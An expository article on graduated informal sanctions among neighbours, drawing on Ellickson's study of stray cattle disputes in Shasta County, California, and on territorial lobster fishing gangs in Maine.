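# Graduated self-help sanctions between neighbours: how informal penalties for crossing a boundary escalate

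## What a ladder of self-help sanctions is

Graduated self-help sanctions are penalties that people impose on one another without a court or the police, starting mild and growing harsher if the offence continues. Neighbours use them to protect pasture, fishing grounds and other resources whose boundaries everyone nearby knows. Legal scholars, economists, anthropologists and sociologists have studied the practice, and they disagree about how much order it can keep, and for whom.

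Take a small dispute. A rancher's cow gets through a gap in the fence and eats fifty dollars' worth of hay that the farmer next door had stacked for the winter. The farmer has a number of possible answers, which run roughly from mild to harsh:

1. bear the loss without asking for redress, which students of disputes call *lumping* it;
2. telephone the rancher and ask her to fetch the cow;
3. tell the other neighbours, truthfully, what happened;
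4. refuse the next favour she asks;
5. drive the cow, if it comes again, to some distant and inconvenient spot;
6. threaten to shoot the cow, and shoot it if it returns;
7. complain to a county official, demand money, and in the end sue.

The order of the sanctions depends partly on local opinion. Ellickson (1986) interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, and ranked a lawsuit as a more serious step there than any private retaliation, including killing an animal.

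The farmer can expect sympathy for such answers only if he and the rancher live under a *norm*, a rule of conduct that people in a group expect of one another and back with informal sanctions, whether or not the law agrees. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, Posner and Rasmusen (1999) distinguish norms as rules that need no government to announce or enforce them. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, add that people must think the conduct right, and they call a regularity without that attitude a convention. Driving on the right can work as a convention because a driver who breaks it risks a crash. But a cow's owner gains when the cow eats a neighbour's hay, so somebody has to penalise the owner.

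A *sanction* is a penalty imposed on someone for breaking a norm, and a *boundary crossing* is an entry, taking or use that the norm reserves for someone else. The cow in the hay is a boundary crossing even where statute puts the duty to fence on the farmer. *Self-help* is action by the injured party or their allies to enforce the norm without a court or the police. The last item on the list is therefore not self-help, though the prospect of it may affect all the milder steps. A *sanction ladder* is a known order of responses in which each step is harsher than the last and is taken only when the milder one has failed. The order must be known because a rancher who cannot foresee the next step has no reason to avoid it.

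A *feud* is a series of retaliations in which each side treats the other's last act as a fresh wrong. When a farmer shoots a rancher's cow, the shooting can belong to a ladder or to a feud, depending on how the rancher sees it. If she sees it as the penalty for months of straying cattle, the matter may end there. If she sees it as an injury, she has a wrong to repay, and whether the exchange then dies down depends on how much harm each side does in return for the harm it received.

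### When a crossing stops paying

Suppose the rancher could mend her fence but would rather have the free hay. Let G be her gain from a crossing, p the chance that the farmer notices and acts, and S the cost to her of what he does. The crossing does not pay when

p × S > G.

If the cow's owner gains 50 dollars from trespassing and her neighbour has a one-in-two chance of noticing, the sanction must cost her more than 100 dollars to deter her. If the cow feeds at night and he notices one time in ten, the sanction must cost her more than 500 dollars. Neighbours who can see each other's fields can therefore deter trespass with much smaller penalties than neighbours who can't.

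Guilt reduces the outside sanction needed to deter misbehaviour. McAdams and Rasmusen point out that misbehaving in secret lets a person escape disapproval but not guilt. If the rancher would feel 20 dollars' worth of guilt whether or not the farmer noticed, the outside sanction would have to outweigh only the remaining 30 dollars of gain, and at even odds anything above 60 dollars would be enough.

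The value of future dealings usually matters more. The two neighbours mend a common fence, lend each other a trailer and help with each other's animals. Suppose these dealings are worth v dollars a year to the rancher, and she values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If the dealings would continue indefinitely, those from next year on are worth 9v dollars to her now. Suppose also that when the farmer notices the crossing, he tells the other neighbours and stops dealing with her. If the embarrassment is as bad for her as losing 10 dollars, her total loss is 10 + 9v dollars. This exceeds the required 100 dollars if the dealings are worth more than 10 dollars a year, in which case the farmer doesn't have to touch her cattle.

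If she instead has an even chance each year of moving away, the value of future dealings falls from 9v to about 0.8v, and they would have to be worth more than 110 dollars a year to have the same effect. A mild penalty that is ample against a neighbour who means to stay can therefore be useless against one who is leaving. Ellickson draws on a related idea, that people without a long future together are less likely to settle their differences between themselves and more likely to turn to the law.

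All this assumes that the farmer will carry out the penalties. If he breaks off relations, he loses her help too, and driving cattle across the county takes a day. Posner and Rasmusen treat this as the main difficulty with any penalty that one designated person must carry out at a loss to himself. In Corsica, custom called on the injured to take vengeance, and neighbours ostracised a man who would not. A gentler solution is to excuse the punisher, as when people overlook a public insult they would ordinarily condemn because the target deserved it. A ladder probably helps in the same way, because a farmer who has telephoned twice and complained to the neighbours can do something on the third occasion that would have looked outrageous on the first.

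Some sanctions require no sacrifice from the punisher. If the rancher's carelessness with her cattle suggests that she will be careless with a borrowed trailer, the farmer protects himself by refusing to lend her his, and would refuse even if he had no wish to punish her.

### Starting low

The ladder begins with a telephone call, which costs the rancher close to nothing, even if 100 dollars is the least that deters. The simplest reason is that many crossings are accidents, as when a gate blows open. A heavy penalty for an accident encourages care, but it can encourage too much, and Posner and Rasmusen warn that over-severe sanctions put people off activities that are worthwhile on balance. The rancher might stop grazing the field by the fence, which would cost her more than the occasional bale costs her neighbour.

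The farmer may also misidentify the cow or its owner. Neighbours make very little of the effort that courts make to avoid punishing the innocent. Posner and Rasmusen think this is tolerable for most norms because the penalties are slight, but they want a public hearing once the penalties become severe. A farmer who telephones the wrong rancher can apologise, but a mistaken shooting leaves an innocent neighbour with a dead animal and a grievance of her own.

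Mild steps are also easy for the person who takes them. Leeson and Coyne observe in *Conflict-Inhibiting Norms* that gossip costs less than a lawsuit, so there is no point in suing where gossip changes conduct equally well. Posner and Rasmusen place the "dirty look" at one end of a range of group sanctions and ostracism at the other. They concede that the look works only when the offender had little to gain, but almost anyone can give one.

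Graduated penalties also provide what economists call marginal deterrence. A person who already faces the worst penalty for a lesser offence has no reason to stop there. Posner and Rasmusen give the example of parents, who would be unwise to make a child feel as guilty about unbrushed teeth as about shoplifting. If the farmer ends all dealings over one bale, he has nothing left to withdraw when the whole herd comes through. Marginal deterrence is also part of the appeal of penalties that rise with repetition, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found among long-lived groups sharing water and pasture.

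Starting with mild penalties can cost the farmer money, as the hay example roughly shows. Suppose the first crossing he notices leads to a telephone call that costs the rancher nothing, the second to gossip that costs her 20 dollars, and the third to him driving her herd so far away that fetching it costs her 150. If we ignore conscience and future dealings and keep the odds that he notices at one in two, she gains 50 dollars from each crossing and expects to lose nothing at the first step, 10 dollars at the second and 75 at the third. A purely calculating rancher therefore continues until the farmer has caught her twice, which takes four crossings on average and costs him 200 dollars of hay. If she had known he would drive off the herd the first time he noticed it, she would never have begun. But under that policy, every neighbour whose gate blew open would have paid 150 dollars for an accident.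 Which policy is better depends on how many neighbours are careless and how many are calculating, which the farmer often won't know.

Some groups have judged leniency too dangerous. The articles of the eighteenth-century pirate captain Bartholomew Roberts, which Leeson and Coyne reproduce, prescribed marooning for a man who cheated the company of a dollar's worth of plunder. Crews were large and armed, and a fight on board could set off the gunpowder. The rules were also written down in advance, so nobody could claim to have misunderstood what they forbade.

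People may also treat a low penalty as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents came late to collect their children. Six centres introduced a fine for lateness and four did not. In the centres with the fine, lateness went up, and it stayed up after they dropped the fine. On the deterrence condition alone, lateness should not have risen, since the fine made coming late more expensive. Some other deterrent must have weakened by more than the fine added. It may have been guilt, since parents who had felt they were imposing on a teacher could now feel they were buying an extra half hour. In the rancher's case, if a charge of 10 dollars a visit relieved her of 20 dollars' worth of guilt, the farmer would be less protected than before.

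Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, which bears more directly on ladders. Before the fine, parents did not know what a centre might do to someone who was always late. The fine showed them that the penalty was mild. If this explanation is right, an offender who receives a mild first penalty may wrongly conclude that no harsher one will follow.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to neighbours. The Haifa fine was a flat sum, and a parent who had paid it owed nothing more. A telephone call about a cow sets no charge and doesn't settle the matter, and the rancher knows that the farmer will remember it. The risk seems greatest when the first step is a small payment with no visible prospect of a harsher penalty.

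The lower steps have no effect on some people. Posner and Rasmusen describe them as people who feel no guilt or shame, have no reputation to lose, or have so few worthwhile dealings with others that they lose nothing by being ostracised. Against such people these steps only cause delay, which Posner and Rasmusen consider one of the main reasons for having laws as well as norms.

### Crime as self-help, and who can afford it

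Towards the top of the ladder, self-help is often illegal. Ellickson mentions a fruit-grower in Mendocino County, California, who shot livestock that had wandered into his unfenced orchard, without first warning their owner, and was convicted. The prosecutor considered the owner the victim, though the grower presumably thought he was the victim himself.

The sociologist Donald Black made a general argument out of this double aspect in *Crime as Social Control* (1983). He defines self-help as the expression of a grievance by unilateral aggression, such as personal violence or the destruction of property. Ellickson's definition is broader and includes gossip. Black argues that much of the conduct that a modern society like the United States classes as crime closely resembles traditional self-help, and that a theory of self-help should therefore be able to predict a good deal of it. On this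 account, someone who slashes the tyres of a man who cheated him is punishing the man as well as committing an offence. Black thus rejects the common belief that law displaced self-help in the West during the Middle Ages and that self-help survives mainly in the stateless societies that anthropologists study.

Black's claim applies to much crime, but not to a thief who picks a stranger's house for its television. It also concerns motive, so it does not show that a person's grievance was sound or his response proportionate. It still matters for ladders, because a person who thinks he is enforcing a rule may continue even when the law treats him as a criminal.

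In Black's wider theory, as *Dispute resolution in China* restates it, law and other forms of social control vary inversely. He therefore expected self-help among the disadvantaged, whom the law protects badly. The standing objection to seeing self-help as a remedy for the poor is that it serves them worst.

Bilz, in *The Puzzle of Delegated Revenge*, traces the objection to the social-contract theories of Hobbes and Locke. If people keep the right to avenge their own injuries, nothing protects those who lack the means to retaliate, and nothing stops quarrels from growing. The first problem follows from the deterrence condition, in which S is whatever the victim is able to inflict. A widow with no sons and no rifle may be unable to impose even a 100-dollar penalty, so nothing would deter people from taking her hay, while a large landowner can impose thousands for a crossing that never took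 place. Ellickson cites an example from the historical literature on nineteenth-century Wyoming, where small ranchers and big cattle companies both practised self-help, but the companies could pay for an armed force. They raised one to invade Johnson County and stop the ranchers from using violence against the companies' herds.

In principle, weak neighbours can make up for their weakness by acting together. Gossip and ostracism need no rifle, and twenty poor neighbours who refuse to help a rich one may hurt him badly. But a group can also use these sanctions against a single household. Ramseyer (2021), in *Ostracism in Japan*, examined court cases that targets of ostracism had brought against their communities. The sanction could be severe, and *Ostracism in Japan* describes how nobody came to help one family transplant its rice, a job that took many hands. Very few of the cases involved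 a community trying to control a member who broke its norms. In most, the community wanted to extract property from someone, harass a rival faction, or hide wrongdoing in which the whole community had a part.

These disputes all ended up in court, and Ramseyer warns that they don't represent ostracism in general. A justified shunning that ended in an apology would not have led to a lawsuit. The cases do show that a group can impose what looks like a sanction when no one has crossed a boundary. The targets sued mainly to have a third party state publicly what had happened, rather than to win damages or see anyone punished.

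## Stray cattle in Shasta County, California

Shasta County lies at the northern end of California's Central Valley, and cattle are its main agricultural product. In the summer of 1982 Ellickson went there to learn how landowners in the foothills north-east of Redding dealt with one another's straying animals. He chose Shasta because its law on straying cattle had changed often, which let him test a prediction by the economist Ronald Coase about how neighbours bargain around such laws. He published his findings in an article, *Of Coase and Cattle*, and later at greater length in a book, *Order Without Law* (1991).

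Most of the county was *open range*, where a cattle owner generally owed nothing if his animals strayed onto unfenced land and did damage. The county's elected Board of Supervisors could turn an area into *closed range*, where the owner had to pay even if he had taken every care. Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in. Nearly all of them thought an owner was responsible for his stray animals in either kind of range. One cattleman compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner cooked by somebody else's wife.

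Ellickson interviewed 73 people, including 28 landowners and 50 officials, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other specialists, with five people in both groups. He looked for landowners who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over the range law, rather than choosing them at random, and he thought them older, richer and longer settled than their neighbours. He used no standard questionnaire, and he suspected a few of them of making their own part in events sound better than it was. As a check he searched court files, and he often heard several versions of the same event. This evidence can show which responses people used and what they thought of them, but it is much weaker on how often they used each one, and it comes from a single county.

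### Small losses and the running tally

Every landowner in the study had found someone else's livestock on his land at least once. They usually put up with the damage, which was small. In 1982 fenced pasture cost about 10 dollars a month for a cow and her calf, so a pair that strayed for a day ate roughly 33 cents' worth of grass. Wild animals ate far more. Thousands of deer crossed the area in late winter, and one rancher expected to find thirty or forty of them in his hayfield every night. In 1973 mountain cattle raided farmer John Woodbury's alfalfa almost weekly, but he said that deer and elk had eaten more of it than the cattle had.

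Most people also expected to be on both sides of such incidents. Even the owners of *ranchettes*, plots of perhaps five to forty acres that had attracted retirees and city people, usually kept dogs, which could harass or kill a neighbour's animals. If the losses roughly evened out over the years, each household ended up about as well off as if everyone had paid for the damage they caused, and nobody had to work out a bill.

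A rancher who found a neighbour's animal in his herd would tell the owner, and the two would often agree to leave it there until the next round-up, which could be months off. The feed might be worth 10 to 100 dollars an animal. The owners of the largest ranches told Ellickson that they had never charged anyone for it or been charged themselves. If a rancher didn't recognise the brand, he took the animal on his next trip to the auction yard and left it for the state's brand inspector, who received about 300 strays a year this way.

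A neighbour who put up with the damage was still expected to telephone the owner. People in Shasta regarded the call as a service rather than a complaint, because it told the owner that a valuable animal was loose. A 600-pound yearling brought about $375 at auction that year. A good neighbour fetched the animal quickly, apologised and thanked the caller. The calls probably also mattered for any later steps, because after three about the same gap in the fence, the owner could no longer claim he didn't know about it, and the caller had learned what sort of neighbour the owner was.

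Lumping, or putting up with the damage, works less well when the cattle always stray in the same direction, because a farmer with no livestock gets nothing back for the grass he loses. Local norms allowed him to keep what Ellickson calls a mental account, a running tally of favours and harms between the two neighbours, and eventually to do something about a lasting imbalance. The tally covered all their dealings. Neighbours in the foothills shared water supplies, repaired common fences, burned brush together and staffed the volunteer fire department. Sociologists call relationships that involve so many kinds of dealings *multiplex*. A rancher whose cows had trampled a field might owe the farmer nothing because he had been generous about water.

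Neighbours who dealt with each other in many ways had something to lose by breaking norms. Some cattlemen, whom Ellickson calls traditionalists, let their herds roam unfenced mountain forest in summer, and the cattle drifted down among the ranchettes. These men were less scrupulous about neighbourly norms than ranchers who kept their stock behind fences. Ellickson suggests this may be because they had fewer and shorter dealings with the people whose gardens their cattle reached.

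Larry Brennan (a pseudonym, like most names in the study) kept a few horses on a large ranchette near the hamlet of Oak Run. He lost six or seven tons of baled hay, which he valued at 300 to 500 dollars, to cattle belonging to a big rancher named Frank Ellis. When Ellis heard of it, he told Brennan to come and take some hay from his barn. Brennan declined. He thought he was partly to blame because he had stacked the hay where there was no fence, and he preferred having Ellis in his debt to being in Ellis's. Accepting the hay would have settled the debt, and he thought leaving it open gave him some leverage over Ellis's future behaviour. He also had a strong legal claim for intentional trespass, though he did not know it.

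Brennan's reasoning holds only if the debtor minds owing or expects to need his creditor later. Ellis cared little what his neighbours thought, and he left the county in 1982, so in hindsight Brennan would probably have done better to take the hay.

### From gossip to dead cattle

Some owners repeatedly let their animals stray and did nothing to make up for it. *The Irrelevance of Law*, the economist David Friedman's review in Reason magazine of the 1991 book, sets out the book's sequence of remedies. The owner is expected to apologise, fetch the animal, take reasonable precautions and make good any serious damage, for instance by helping to replant a neighbour's tomatoes. If he persistently fails to do so, the victim truthfully tells others that he is a bad neighbour. If that doesn't work, the victim may move the straying animals a long way off and, in extreme cases, injure them. Good neighbours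 almost never go to court. The owner can stop the sequence at any point by making amends.

Gossip could work because reputation mattered to most residents. Some ranching families had lived in the foothills for generations and meant to stay, and a family that was rude about a stray might worry about its reputation. One resident told Ellickson that he had deliberately spread a story about a traditionalist who had been impolite when he came to collect some mountain cattle. The traditionalist apologised. According to the book, the story had to be true, presumably because a false one would itself be a wrong and would give the target a grievance.

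The anthropologist Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors*, finds this evidence thin because it consists of general remarks that people gossip all the time and reports by people who had done the gossiping themselves. She is right that a single apology doesn't establish much, especially when the man telling the story also claims the credit. The interviews are better evidence that people were willing to gossip than that gossip worked. McAdams (1996), in *Group Norms, Gossip, and Blackmail*, assumes that people enjoy passing on news about people they know, which would make gossip a sanction that requires no sacrifice from the punisher.

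When gossip failed, people considered harsher measures justified. Two interviewees had driven trespassing cattle somewhere extremely inconvenient for the owner, which is easiest in unfenced country. The owner then had to find his animals and bring them home, though he normally got them back unharmed. The law allowed a landowner to use reasonable force to drive animals off his land, but not necessarily to drive them far. Ellickson cites an 1836 New Hampshire case in which a man who had driven a neighbour's flock three miles had to pay for eight sheep that died.

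Another common response was to threaten to kill the animal if it came back. Six landowners readily volunteered to Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he thought them no less civilised than the others. He also learned the identity of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, and another landowner described running an uncooperative neighbour's steer into a fence. Many years earlier, a neighbour's bull had repeatedly come onto one rancher's land. The rancher told an important law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate it, and the official replied that he "would have deaf ears" if that happened. The rancher said he then castrated the bull.

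Killing a neighbour's straying livestock was a crime in California, although the people who threatened to do it may not have known this. Cattle owners took the danger seriously. One traditionalist said he responded to complaints from ranchette owners because he feared they would poison or shoot his stock. A rural judge remarked that a vicious animal was likely to "disappear" if its owner didn't control it.

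Ellickson could not estimate how often people resorted to violence against animals, yet he was sure that fear of it was one of the main things keeping order. Both could be true, since the memory of a few shootings could lead many people to maintain their fences. But the claim about fear rests on a handful of conversations. The apparently high rate of six threats among 28 landowners probably overstates the rate among all landowners, because he had looked for people with trespass troubles.

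Residents thought a victim should respond in a measured way, "just enough to 'get even'", as Ellickson puts it. Killing a cow seems out of proportion at first. Pasture for a cow and calf cost 10 dollars a month, so the pair would have to graze for more than three years to eat grass worth as much as one yearling at auction. Nobody in the study defended killing an animal for grazing once.

Killing or injuring a stray animal looks less extreme when weighed against all the earlier trouble between the neighbours, which might include months of visits, broken fences and a ruined garden. Bulls were a greater worry than cows. They weighed about a ton, two people had barely escaped being gored, and owners of good cows feared calves of poor pedigree. Castrating a bull removed the breeding risk and left its owner with an animal he could still sell for beef. People felt justified in killing or injuring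 an animal particularly when they had warned its owner first.

The theoretical part of the book uses the same idea of keeping level. Caplan (1992) explains in a review that it starts from tit-for-tat, in which a player answers cooperation with cooperation and a bad turn with a bad turn. The book also considers a game called Even-Up, in which the two players together can be better off if one of them stops contributing. Suppose two neighbours share a ditch and only one of them owns a tractor. It would be wasteful for both to dig, but if the same man digs every year he will tire of it. According to the book, the other player keeps the cooperation going by making a side-payment, which in this case might be hay or help with the branding.

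Each neighbour keeps his own tally of wrongs, so an attempt to get even can start a feud when the tallies differ widely. A farmer may remember cattle straying onto his land nine times when the rancher remembers four, or he may count a child's fright as a serious injury when the rancher sees only some spilt hay.

### Why a lawsuit ranked above a dead cow

Ellickson ranks the countermeasures against bad neighbours from least to most serious: self-help retaliation, which includes violence against animals; a complaint to the county authorities; a claim for money made without a lawyer; and a formal legal claim. Reporting a neighbour to an official was therefore a more serious step in the foothills than committing a crime against his cattle. Ellickson inferred this order from what people told him and what they did, since he had no questionnaire asking them to rank the steps.

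Longtime ranchers prided themselves on settling their own problems and went to officials only about stolen cattle. Ranchette owners were more willing to call, especially those new to country life. Their calls usually went to Brad Bogue, the county's Animal Control Officer, who would find the owner and ask him to fetch the animal. In about half the cases the caller already knew who owned the animal, and presumably hoped the owner would pay more attention to an official. Bogue might mention his power to impound strays, but this was mostly a bluff. His office impounded one bovine between 1980 and 1982, and the district attorney from 1965 to 1979 could not recall a single prosecution for cattle trespass on private land.

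The Board of Supervisors could make a more serious threat, which was to close the range. Cattlemen feared a closure mainly because they believed it would make them liable when their animals collided with cars. In the summer of 1973, mountain cattle entered Woodbury's alfalfa more than a dozen times. Woodbury said he telephoned his county supervisor, John Caton, each time. That December the board closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain. Cattlemen who came to regret the closure named the area "Caton's Folly".

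Who bears the loss may explain a good part of the ranking. When a farmer shoots a cow, the loss falls on one owner, usually the one who let it stray. A closure applies to every cattleman in the area, including those whose animals have never strayed. Norman Wagoner, a former supervisor, used this when complaints came in. He called the local ranchers together and advised them to put pressure on the offender or risk a closure, which gave ranchers who had suffered no trespass a reason to join in the informal sanctions.

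Money claims were rare as well. The two insurance companies most likely to cover such losses received fewer than ten claims a year from the county, and a typical one concerned a ranchette owner's horse that had trampled somebody's shrubs. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember one claim by a rancher for trespass damage in twenty years. People associated cash with dealings between strangers, and even an offer of money could cause trouble. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle destroyed less than 100 dollars' worth of a neighbour's corn, he had to work hard to persuade the neighbour to accept payment. Decades earlier, other cattlemen had rebuked a man for paying damages because they thought it set a bad precedent.

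In most years nobody in the county filed a private suit over trespassing livestock. Ellickson established this from court files and the memories of court staff. The courts did not index cases by subject, and he read all the complaints only for recent periods of about eleven months. A clerk who had worked in one court for eleven years could not recall any small claims about animal trespass, although a ranchette owner named Doug Heinz had filed one there in January 1981. The clerk's lapse suggests that the true number was a little higher than the staff remembered, but it was still tiny for a place where everybody had suffered a trespass.

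Landowners said they did not sue because lawsuits left hard feelings, because only the lawyers made money, or because things would balance out in the long run. Wagoner said that "being good neighbors means no lawsuits". About half of these remarks came from people with land in closed range, who had the strongest legal claims to give up. Ellickson also cites the legal scholar Marc Galanter's observation that Americans usually treat a lawsuit as an irreparable breach between the parties. Two neighbours can add a dead cow to their tally of favours and wrongs and carry on, at least if both think the killing was deserved. In a lawsuit, a stranger decides the dispute without regard to past favours, such as help with a fence.

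Yngvesson argues, less flatteringly, that people may have put up with their losses because they had few other options. A criminal court would probably have dismissed a complaint about a neighbour's cows as a nuisance. A civil suit meant filing fees and perhaps a lawyer, to recover a few hundred dollars at most, and many ranchette owners were not well off. She adds that county officials discouraged claims by telling victims about cattlemen's rights in open range. On this view, the law produced some of what looks like neighbourly restraint.

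The cost of suing may well have kept some ranchette owners out of court, since they did complain to officials, which was free. But it is a poor explanation for the ranchers, who didn't send claims to their neighbours' insurers either, though doing so costs very little. It also can't explain why O'Hara's neighbour was reluctant to accept money that O'Hara was pressing on him. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, suggests that the two groups may also have differed because the newcomers had grown used to official help in the places they came from.

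Brigham also objects that the book defines law too narrowly, as the rules and institutions that lawyers know. He argues that law is present throughout the story because ownership is itself a legal matter. This seems right as far as it goes. A farmer can resent a cow in his field only if everyone agrees that the field is his, and in Shasta County deeds and leases had settled most such questions long before any cattle strayed. Neighbours therefore used informal sanctions to enforce boundaries they didn't need to establish themselves.

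The norm against suing applied only among neighbours. Yngvesson recalls from the book that a traditionalist, Bob Moquet, and his brother repeatedly brought small claims against motorists who had killed their cattle on the roads. The book treats Moquet as something of a deviant, but also describes such suits as not wholly out of place against truckers, who were strangers. McAdams notes that legal rules dominated disputes over highway collisions in general. A trucker passing through had no reputation in Oak Run and shared no fence with anyone there, so the Moquets had few ways to penalise him other than suing.

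### Frank Ellis

Neighbours could use all the informal sanctions against Ellis, but these had little effect on him. He was a rancher and real estate broker who arrived in about 1973, at age 58, and bought 2,500 acres near Oak Run. By 1981 he was running two to three thousand cattle at large in an area where almost every other rancher used fences. His men drove the herds across other people's unfenced land and let them feed there. He believed that open-range law allowed this, but that law covered only accidental straying. He declined to be interviewed, so the account of his conduct comes largely from people who disliked him, many of whom called him a bully.

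At least eight ranchette owners built fences at their own expense to keep Ellis's animals out. Gossip among them had no effect, because he didn't care what they thought. They then reported him to the directors of the Shasta County Cattlemen's Association, thinking that a big cattleman would at least care about the opinion of other big cattlemen, but that failed too. The association's president later told the supervisors that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because he hadn't been in the county long, although he had been there for almost nine years.

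The length of his residence is probably not the whole explanation. The book predicts that informal control will work in a close-knit group. By its definition, which McAdams quotes, each member of such a group has a real chance of using power against the others, and they all know a good deal about how the others behave. *A Hypothesis of Wealth Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson 1989) likewise says that close ties let people both monitor their neighbours and use self-help against them. Monitoring was easy in Oak Run because two thousand cattle were so visible, but the ranchette owners lacked power over Ellis. He grazed their land without asking and seems to have needed little else from them, so they had almost nothing to withhold.

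Some residents apparently penalized Ellis for his stray cattle by stealing from his herd. One man told Ellickson that people in the area were doing this, and he proposed a T-shirt saying that everyone in Oak Run ate Ellis beef.

Doug Heinz went further than anyone else. He was a craftsman from southern California who had moved to a twenty-acre ranchette in 1978 and kept a few animals behind a five-strand barbed wire fence. In 1979 Ellis's cattle got through the fence three or four times. When Heinz telephoned, Ellis sent men who chased the cows around the field until they were tired enough to coax out. The chases damaged the fence, and the men never repaired it. Then, one snowy day, Heinz found that Ellis's men had put down hay for 200 cattle in his narrow driveway. Some of the cows had just calved and were skittish, and they frightened his small children.

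Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff. Ellis later told acquaintances that Heinz had also begun to talk of "dead cattle". The next time animals broke through, Heinz penned three of them for three months without telling Ellis. This was a badly designed sanction because Ellis could not respond to a penalty he didn't know about. Heinz also endangered his legal right to recover the cost of keeping the animals by failing to notify the authorities. When Ellis found out, Heinz agreed to return the cattle in exchange for payment. Ellis promised to pay, got his cattle back, and then refused. Whenever Heinz raised the debt, Ellis called him "boy".

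On 8 January 1981 Heinz filed a small claim for 750 dollars, for property damage, feed and boarding. Eight days later Ellis, who kept a lawyer on retainer, countersued for at least fifteen times as much. He demanded 1,500 dollars in compensation and 10,000 in punitive damages for two cows that he accused Heinz of shooting, plus an amount for the weight that the three captive animals had lost. Heinz denied shooting any cows and hired a lawyer, who threatened to sue Ellis for malicious prosecution. In December they settled, and Ellis's insurance company paid Heinz 300 dollars in damages and 100 towards his legal fees.

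Ellickson found only one other trespass dispute in the area in which the victim had turned to a lawyer. Tom Hailey discovered cattle belonging to Curtis McCall on his partly fenced land, and McCall behaved as though they had wandered in. Hailey then found a salt block there, which suggested that McCall had put the cattle there on purpose. He seized the block, consulted a lawyer and eventually obtained a small payment. Hailey and Heinz had both first tried to settle their disputes informally, but each concluded that his opponent was lying, and a running tally is of little use when neighbours don't believe each other's account of what happened.

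Neighbours described all four men as "odd ducks" or "bad apples", and Ellickson treats them as people who had never properly absorbed the local norms. Yngvesson calls the Ellis–Heinz dispute a feud and objects to dismissing it this way. In her view, newcomers and old ranching families contested what the county's order should be through such fights. Ellickson's explanation also risks being circular, because if anyone who sues counts as an outsider, no lawsuit can count against the norm. This hardly affects the claim that suits were rare, since two lawyers' cases are few however one classifies the people involved. It matters more for the picture of a close-knit society, because the county's population grew by almost half during the 1970s and recent arrivals were not much of an exception.

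While his suit was pending, Heinz also tried to change the law. In the autumn of 1981 he drew up a petition to close 96 square miles of range, enough to cover all of Ellis's operations. Some of his allies had wanted to ask the Cattlemen's Association to speak to Ellis first, but he went ahead without consulting them. He and his supporters collected 42 signatures. Wayne Thompson, a sheep rancher, organised a counter-petition and got 146. Larry Brennan drafted it for him, even though Ellis's cattle had eaten Brennan's hay. Ellickson attributes the margin to Heinz's temper and his lack of roots in the area. The petition's breadth can't have helped, since it would have changed the law for every cattle owner in the area to restrain Ellis.

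Caton used the same threat for a narrower purpose. In the spring of 1981 he had told Ellis that he would support a closure unless Ellis fenced a dangerous three-mile stretch of the Oak Run Road. Ellis promised to fence it but did nothing all summer. Caton reminded Ellis after Heinz delivered his petition, and the fence was up by the time of the hearing on 2 February 1982. It may have cost Ellis as much as 10,000 dollars, 25 times what his insurer had paid to settle the lawsuit. With the road fenced and most speakers at the hearing against a closure, Caton recommended leaving the range open, and the board agreed unanimously. The fence made motorists safer but did not help Heinz, whose land lay between it and Ellis's ranch.

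Heinz moved to Redding a few days later, into a house he had been planning since 1980. Ellis had bought hundreds of cattle on credit, beef prices had fallen, and his banks were already repossessing the animals when the board met. Once the herd was gone, the threat of a closure no longer gave him a reason to keep the fence. He left the county in May and had his men destroy the fence on his way out.

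## Lobster grounds on the coast of Maine

Lobster fishers in Maine defend stretches of sea floor that no law assigns to them, whereas landowners in Shasta County held deeds to the fields that their neighbours' cattle got into. A newcomer needs a state licence to trap lobsters, but also has to be accepted by the people who fish out of a particular harbour, a group that the anthropologist James Acheson called a *harbour gang*. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, describe gangs of eight to fifty boats, whose members mostly live in one town and come from long-established families. Each gang claims an area, usually smaller than 100 square miles, where only its members may set traps, and nearby fishers know which coves and ledges mark its limits. Most mainland gangs guard the water near the harbour closely and care less about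 the edges, while island gangs tend to defend their whole area up to a sharp line. *Capturing the Commons*, a study of how these territories have changed, notes that the state did not recognise them and that fishers upheld them by breaking the law.

Each lobster trap sits on the bottom, tied by a rope to a buoy in colours that its owner has registered with the state, so anyone who passes can see who has crossed the boundary. Because the traps are unattended, whoever punishes the intruder can do it in fog or before dawn, when the punisher is hard to catch.

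### From a knot to a cut rope

The mildest response is a spoken warning or a note. Acheson and Gardner (2014), in *Fishing failure and success in the Gulf of Maine*, also mention tying two half hitches, a simple knot, round the intruder's buoy. The knot does no damage and takes a moment to undo, but the intruder learns that somebody objects to his trap and could just as easily have cut the rope. Unlike a spoken threat, the knot proves that the sender can reach the gear. To judge whether the sender is willing to destroy it, the intruder has to go by what has happened to other people's traps.

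A knot also can't be an accident. Ropes chafe, storms drag traps away and boats run over buoys, so a fisher who loses one trap may never suspect it was a warning. Destroying gear is a rather expensive way to warn someone, because the damage has to be large enough to stand out from ordinary losses.

A contributor to the boating magazine Points East, who set traps along two islands in Casco Bay, once pulled up an unusually heavy trap and found four bricks in it and no lobsters. He guessed that his line had tangled with a local lobsterman's gear, and he felt lucky that nobody had cut it. Whoever left the bricks had taken the trouble to haul the trap, open it and put it back. A fisher who hauls an intruder's trap can also leave its door open, so that the owner loses his catch but keeps the trap.

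Some acts are harder to interpret. In Daily Kos' *Lobster Tales Squished Traps*, a lobsterman describes a former friend who began dropping traps so close to his that their lines kept tangling. When the friend hauled his own traps, he would cut the writer's line and retie it with a hard knot to avoid untangling it. Between strangers whose lines had tangled by chance, retying the line might seem courteous, because it saved the trap. The writer took the closely placed traps as the first hint that he was unwelcome. He had worked with the man for years and was probably right, but an outsider could easily have missed the hint.

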